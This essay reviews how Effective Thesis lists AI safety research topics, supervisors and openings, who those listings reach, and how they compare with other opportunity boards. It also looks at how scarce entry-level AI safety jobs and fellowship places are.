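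Effective Thesis also returned to its original idea of collecting topics in August 2024, when it put together a prototype database of AI safety research questions, many of them about AI governance. One question is which developer should be liable when harm results from several AI systems interacting rather than from any single system. Another is whether Californian AI laws influence other states and countries, as the state's environmental standards for cars have. Most entries name a researcher or institute, so a student knows whose work to read first.

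The prototype was less helpful with the obstacles that come after choosing a topic. Many entries had the same note about funding ("Possibly, please contact us") and the same range of degree levels, from undergraduate to PhD. Students could not tell which questions were small enough for a bachelor's thesis, although overly large topics had already been a problem in the collection Effective Thesis made in its first year. Effective Thesis's *Thesis Questions*, the public page for this and similar databases, was unfinished in November 2025, with placeholder text in place of some buttons. One of its featured questions, how to design AI systems that reliably follow human values as they become more capable, covered most of the field of AI alignment and was too large for any doctoral student to answer in one thesis.

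The current programmes offer more support. In November 2026, Effective Thesis described the Accelerator as a free eight-week course that takes three to eight hours a week. Students compare possible topics and write a thesis proposal. Staff run some groups online, and trained facilitators called campus directors run others, typically for four to six students at their own universities. People who miss the start can take a self-paced version.

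The fellowships offer more, because they come with a mentor. According to Effective Thesis's *Fellowship* page of November 2026, fellows spend up to ten hours a week for two or three months on a specific project with an outside researcher or organisation. Applicants complete a test task, then have a call with Effective Thesis and a final interview with the mentor. The AI safety projects include one on making limits on computing power verifiable and another on subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. The fellowships are generally unpaid, which matters little to a student who has to write a thesis anyway but may rule them out for a graduate who needs an income.

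### Whom did the listings reach?

In its 2022 evaluation, Effective Thesis said it was acting "primarily as an internal service for the EA community". About 60% of its users had already spent significant time on EA's ideas and community when they applied. Most newsletter subscribers were also fairly engaged with EA, and about half had heard of Effective Thesis through EA sources.

Effective Thesis wanted this audience for the supervisor database. It had hoped the newsletter would reach more newcomers, because research openings should interest plenty of students outside EA.

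These figures make it unlikely that the newsletter brought many new people into AI safety. Someone who already follows EA discussions will probably hear about the best-known fellowships eventually, but may not know the AI safety job market well. For example, an economics student in a university EA group may not know which research groups take interns. This could help explain why so many respondents said the newsletter was their only source for most of its openings.

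Effective Thesis replied that it might be making the EA community more diverse by attracting people from countries, and perhaps disciplines, that are less common in it. Its coaching applicants came from almost 50 disciplines, and 45% were from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia or Canada, compared with 69% of people in the EA community. Effective Thesis called this evidence uncertain because so much data was missing.

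The difference between countries is large enough that it is probably real. But it doesn't show that the listings reached newcomers, because a student in Brazil or India may have been reading about EA for years.

The current programmes seem to have a similar reach. The Accelerator has had one group for AI safety in Southeast Asia and another for development in Africa. But six of the nine campus directors whom Effective Thesis introduced on its website in November 2026 help run or have founded an EA group, and the organisation tells applicants that some knowledge of EA principles is helpful.

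### Other lists in 2026

The EA Opportunities Board is the broadest alternative. Students and young professionals ran it for years as a list of internships, volunteering and part-time work, until the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took over in early 2025. Few people seem to have known about it then. Agnes, the CEA designer responsible for the board, reported in *No one knows what the Opportunities board is, and other updates* that none of a group of "very online EAs" she asked had heard of it. According to CEA's *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (July 2026), monthly visitors have since grown from about 1,500 to 7,900.

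Two others deal only with AI safety. AISafety.com, a website that collects resources for the field, sends a weekly email of new events and training programmes. Robertson created it by merging two earlier newsletters (*Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*, 2024). 80,000 Hours has a public table, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, which listed 58 academics in November 2025.

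| List | What it covers | Research only? | Latest sign of activity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Thesis's opportunities board | Openings in all its research directions | Yes | Page online in January 2026 | Public |
| Effective Thesis's funding database | PhD and early-career funding in all its research directions | Yes | Page online in December 2025 | Public |
| Effective Thesis's supervisor database | Academics in all its research directions | Yes | Log-in page online in March 2026 | By application or with coaching |
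| EA Opportunities Board | Jobs, fellowships, courses and volunteering on many problems | No | Entries a day old in August 2026 | Public, with a weekly email |
| AISafety.com newsletter | AI safety events and training | No | Feed live in June 2026 | Weekly email |
| 80,000 Hours supervisor table | Technical AI safety academics | Yes | Table online in November 2025 | Public |

If the opportunities newsletter has stopped, students would mainly lose its focus on research. On 13 August 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board had 985 entries, which included a PhD studentship in trustworthy AI in Sheffield and a place to work with Neel Nanda, but also jobs for a finance manager and an accounting clerk. Visitors can narrow the list. In June the board's page for *Effective altruism fellowships* had 68 entries, few enough to read through.

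Most of the board's entries come from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, another careers organisation, so a student who follows all three will see many of the same openings. In July 2026 Probably Good recommended 80,000 Hours for people interested mainly in AI safety, the EA board for more traditional EA roles, and its own board for the widest range. It also said that it and 80,000 Hours were stricter than the EA board about removing expired roles.

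AISafety.com is probably a better place to start for someone who wants training rather than a job. Its team announced in *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* that the site would show how hard each programme is to get into and what it costs or pays, and would keep a permanent list of programmes that run repeatedly. A student can use that list to prepare months before applications open.

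For finding a supervisor, the 80,000 Hours table is easier to use than Effective Thesis's database because students don't have to apply for access. It groups academics into areas such as interpretability (11 people) and truthful and honest AI (13), but does not show who is taking students. All the areas are technical, so a student of AI governance would do better to apply to Effective Thesis. The table is also little help to students who want to stay outside Europe and North America, because only three of the 58 academics work elsewhere, two in Israel and one in Australia.

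In 2022 Effective Thesis worried that its services might crowd out similar projects, so it planned to keep in touch with the people running them and to publish a post on where new projects would be most useful. Some services have since consolidated, though not around Effective Thesis. By November 2024, AI Safety Fundamentals had given up its own job board and was sending people to the one at 80,000 Hours, according to its *Working on AI Safety*.

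Overlap between lists can be useful because the same opening can reach different people. CEA found that 48% of visitors to its board were not using the other popular boards. A list that stays online without updates is a worse problem than overlap, because it wastes applicants' time and may discourage someone else from building a replacement. Effective Thesis could remove most of that risk by putting the date of the last update on each page.

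### What can a list do when places are scarce?

AI safety may have too few openings for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies taken directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were accessible to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles.

The 6% figure probably underestimates the share of jobs a beginner could get. A job counted as accessible only if its title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or its description asked for at most two years' experience. About half the vacancies had neither a junior nor a senior label, and some of those might well go to a talented beginner. The sample is also small, and includes jobs such as chief of staff that have little to do with research. But where employers did state a minimum level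 of experience, the median was four years, so labelling alone probably doesn't explain the shortage of jobs for beginners.

Students more often enter AI safety research through fellowships, and there are more of these than when the newsletter started. MATS, a leading AI safety research fellowship, takes about 120 fellows per cohort, with about 100 mentors. The AI company Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from their fellowship. These figures don't include an acceptance rate, but the number of mentors limits the size of MATS, so a newsletter that sends it more applicants doesn't create more places.

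A fellowship does not always lead straight to a job either. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (January 2026) examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that 72 (11%) did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, another AI safety fellowship. Some may have failed to find a job, while others may have needed six months of training rather than three. In either case, they took places that first-time applicants might otherwise have had.

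The same data is more encouraging for newcomers in one respect, as only 12% of the fellows had done another AI safety fellowship before. The true figure may be higher, because the author relied on LinkedIn, where people are less likely to mention junior programmes. Most of the fellows now working in AI safety were at non-profits. The author judged who counted as working in the field quickly, and partly with AI tools, and called the results directional.

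Even when places are scarce, a list can help an individual applicant a lot. Suppose a student has a 10% chance at each programme and the results are independent. Applying to three gives a 27% chance of at least one offer, and applying to five gives 41%. In practice the gain is smaller, because programmes often reject an applicant for the same reasons. The chance at each programme also falls if everyone who reads the list applies to two more.

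The field gains only if the list leads to better candidates getting places. The gain could be considerable if the list reaches a strong candidate in a country where few people have heard of these programmes, and if the selectors can recognise that candidate's ability. If the extra applicants are about as good as the existing ones, the main effect is more work for everyone involved.

The listings can be more useful when they lead to places outside the well-known programmes. A machine learning professor with university funding and no safety students might take one on if a suitable applicant wrote to them. That would add a researcher to AI safety without displacing another applicant, so the supervisor database is worth keeping up to date. Effective Thesis's fellowships can also add capacity if the mentors would not otherwise have supervised anyone, but each fellowship requires a mentor's time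 as well as a listing.
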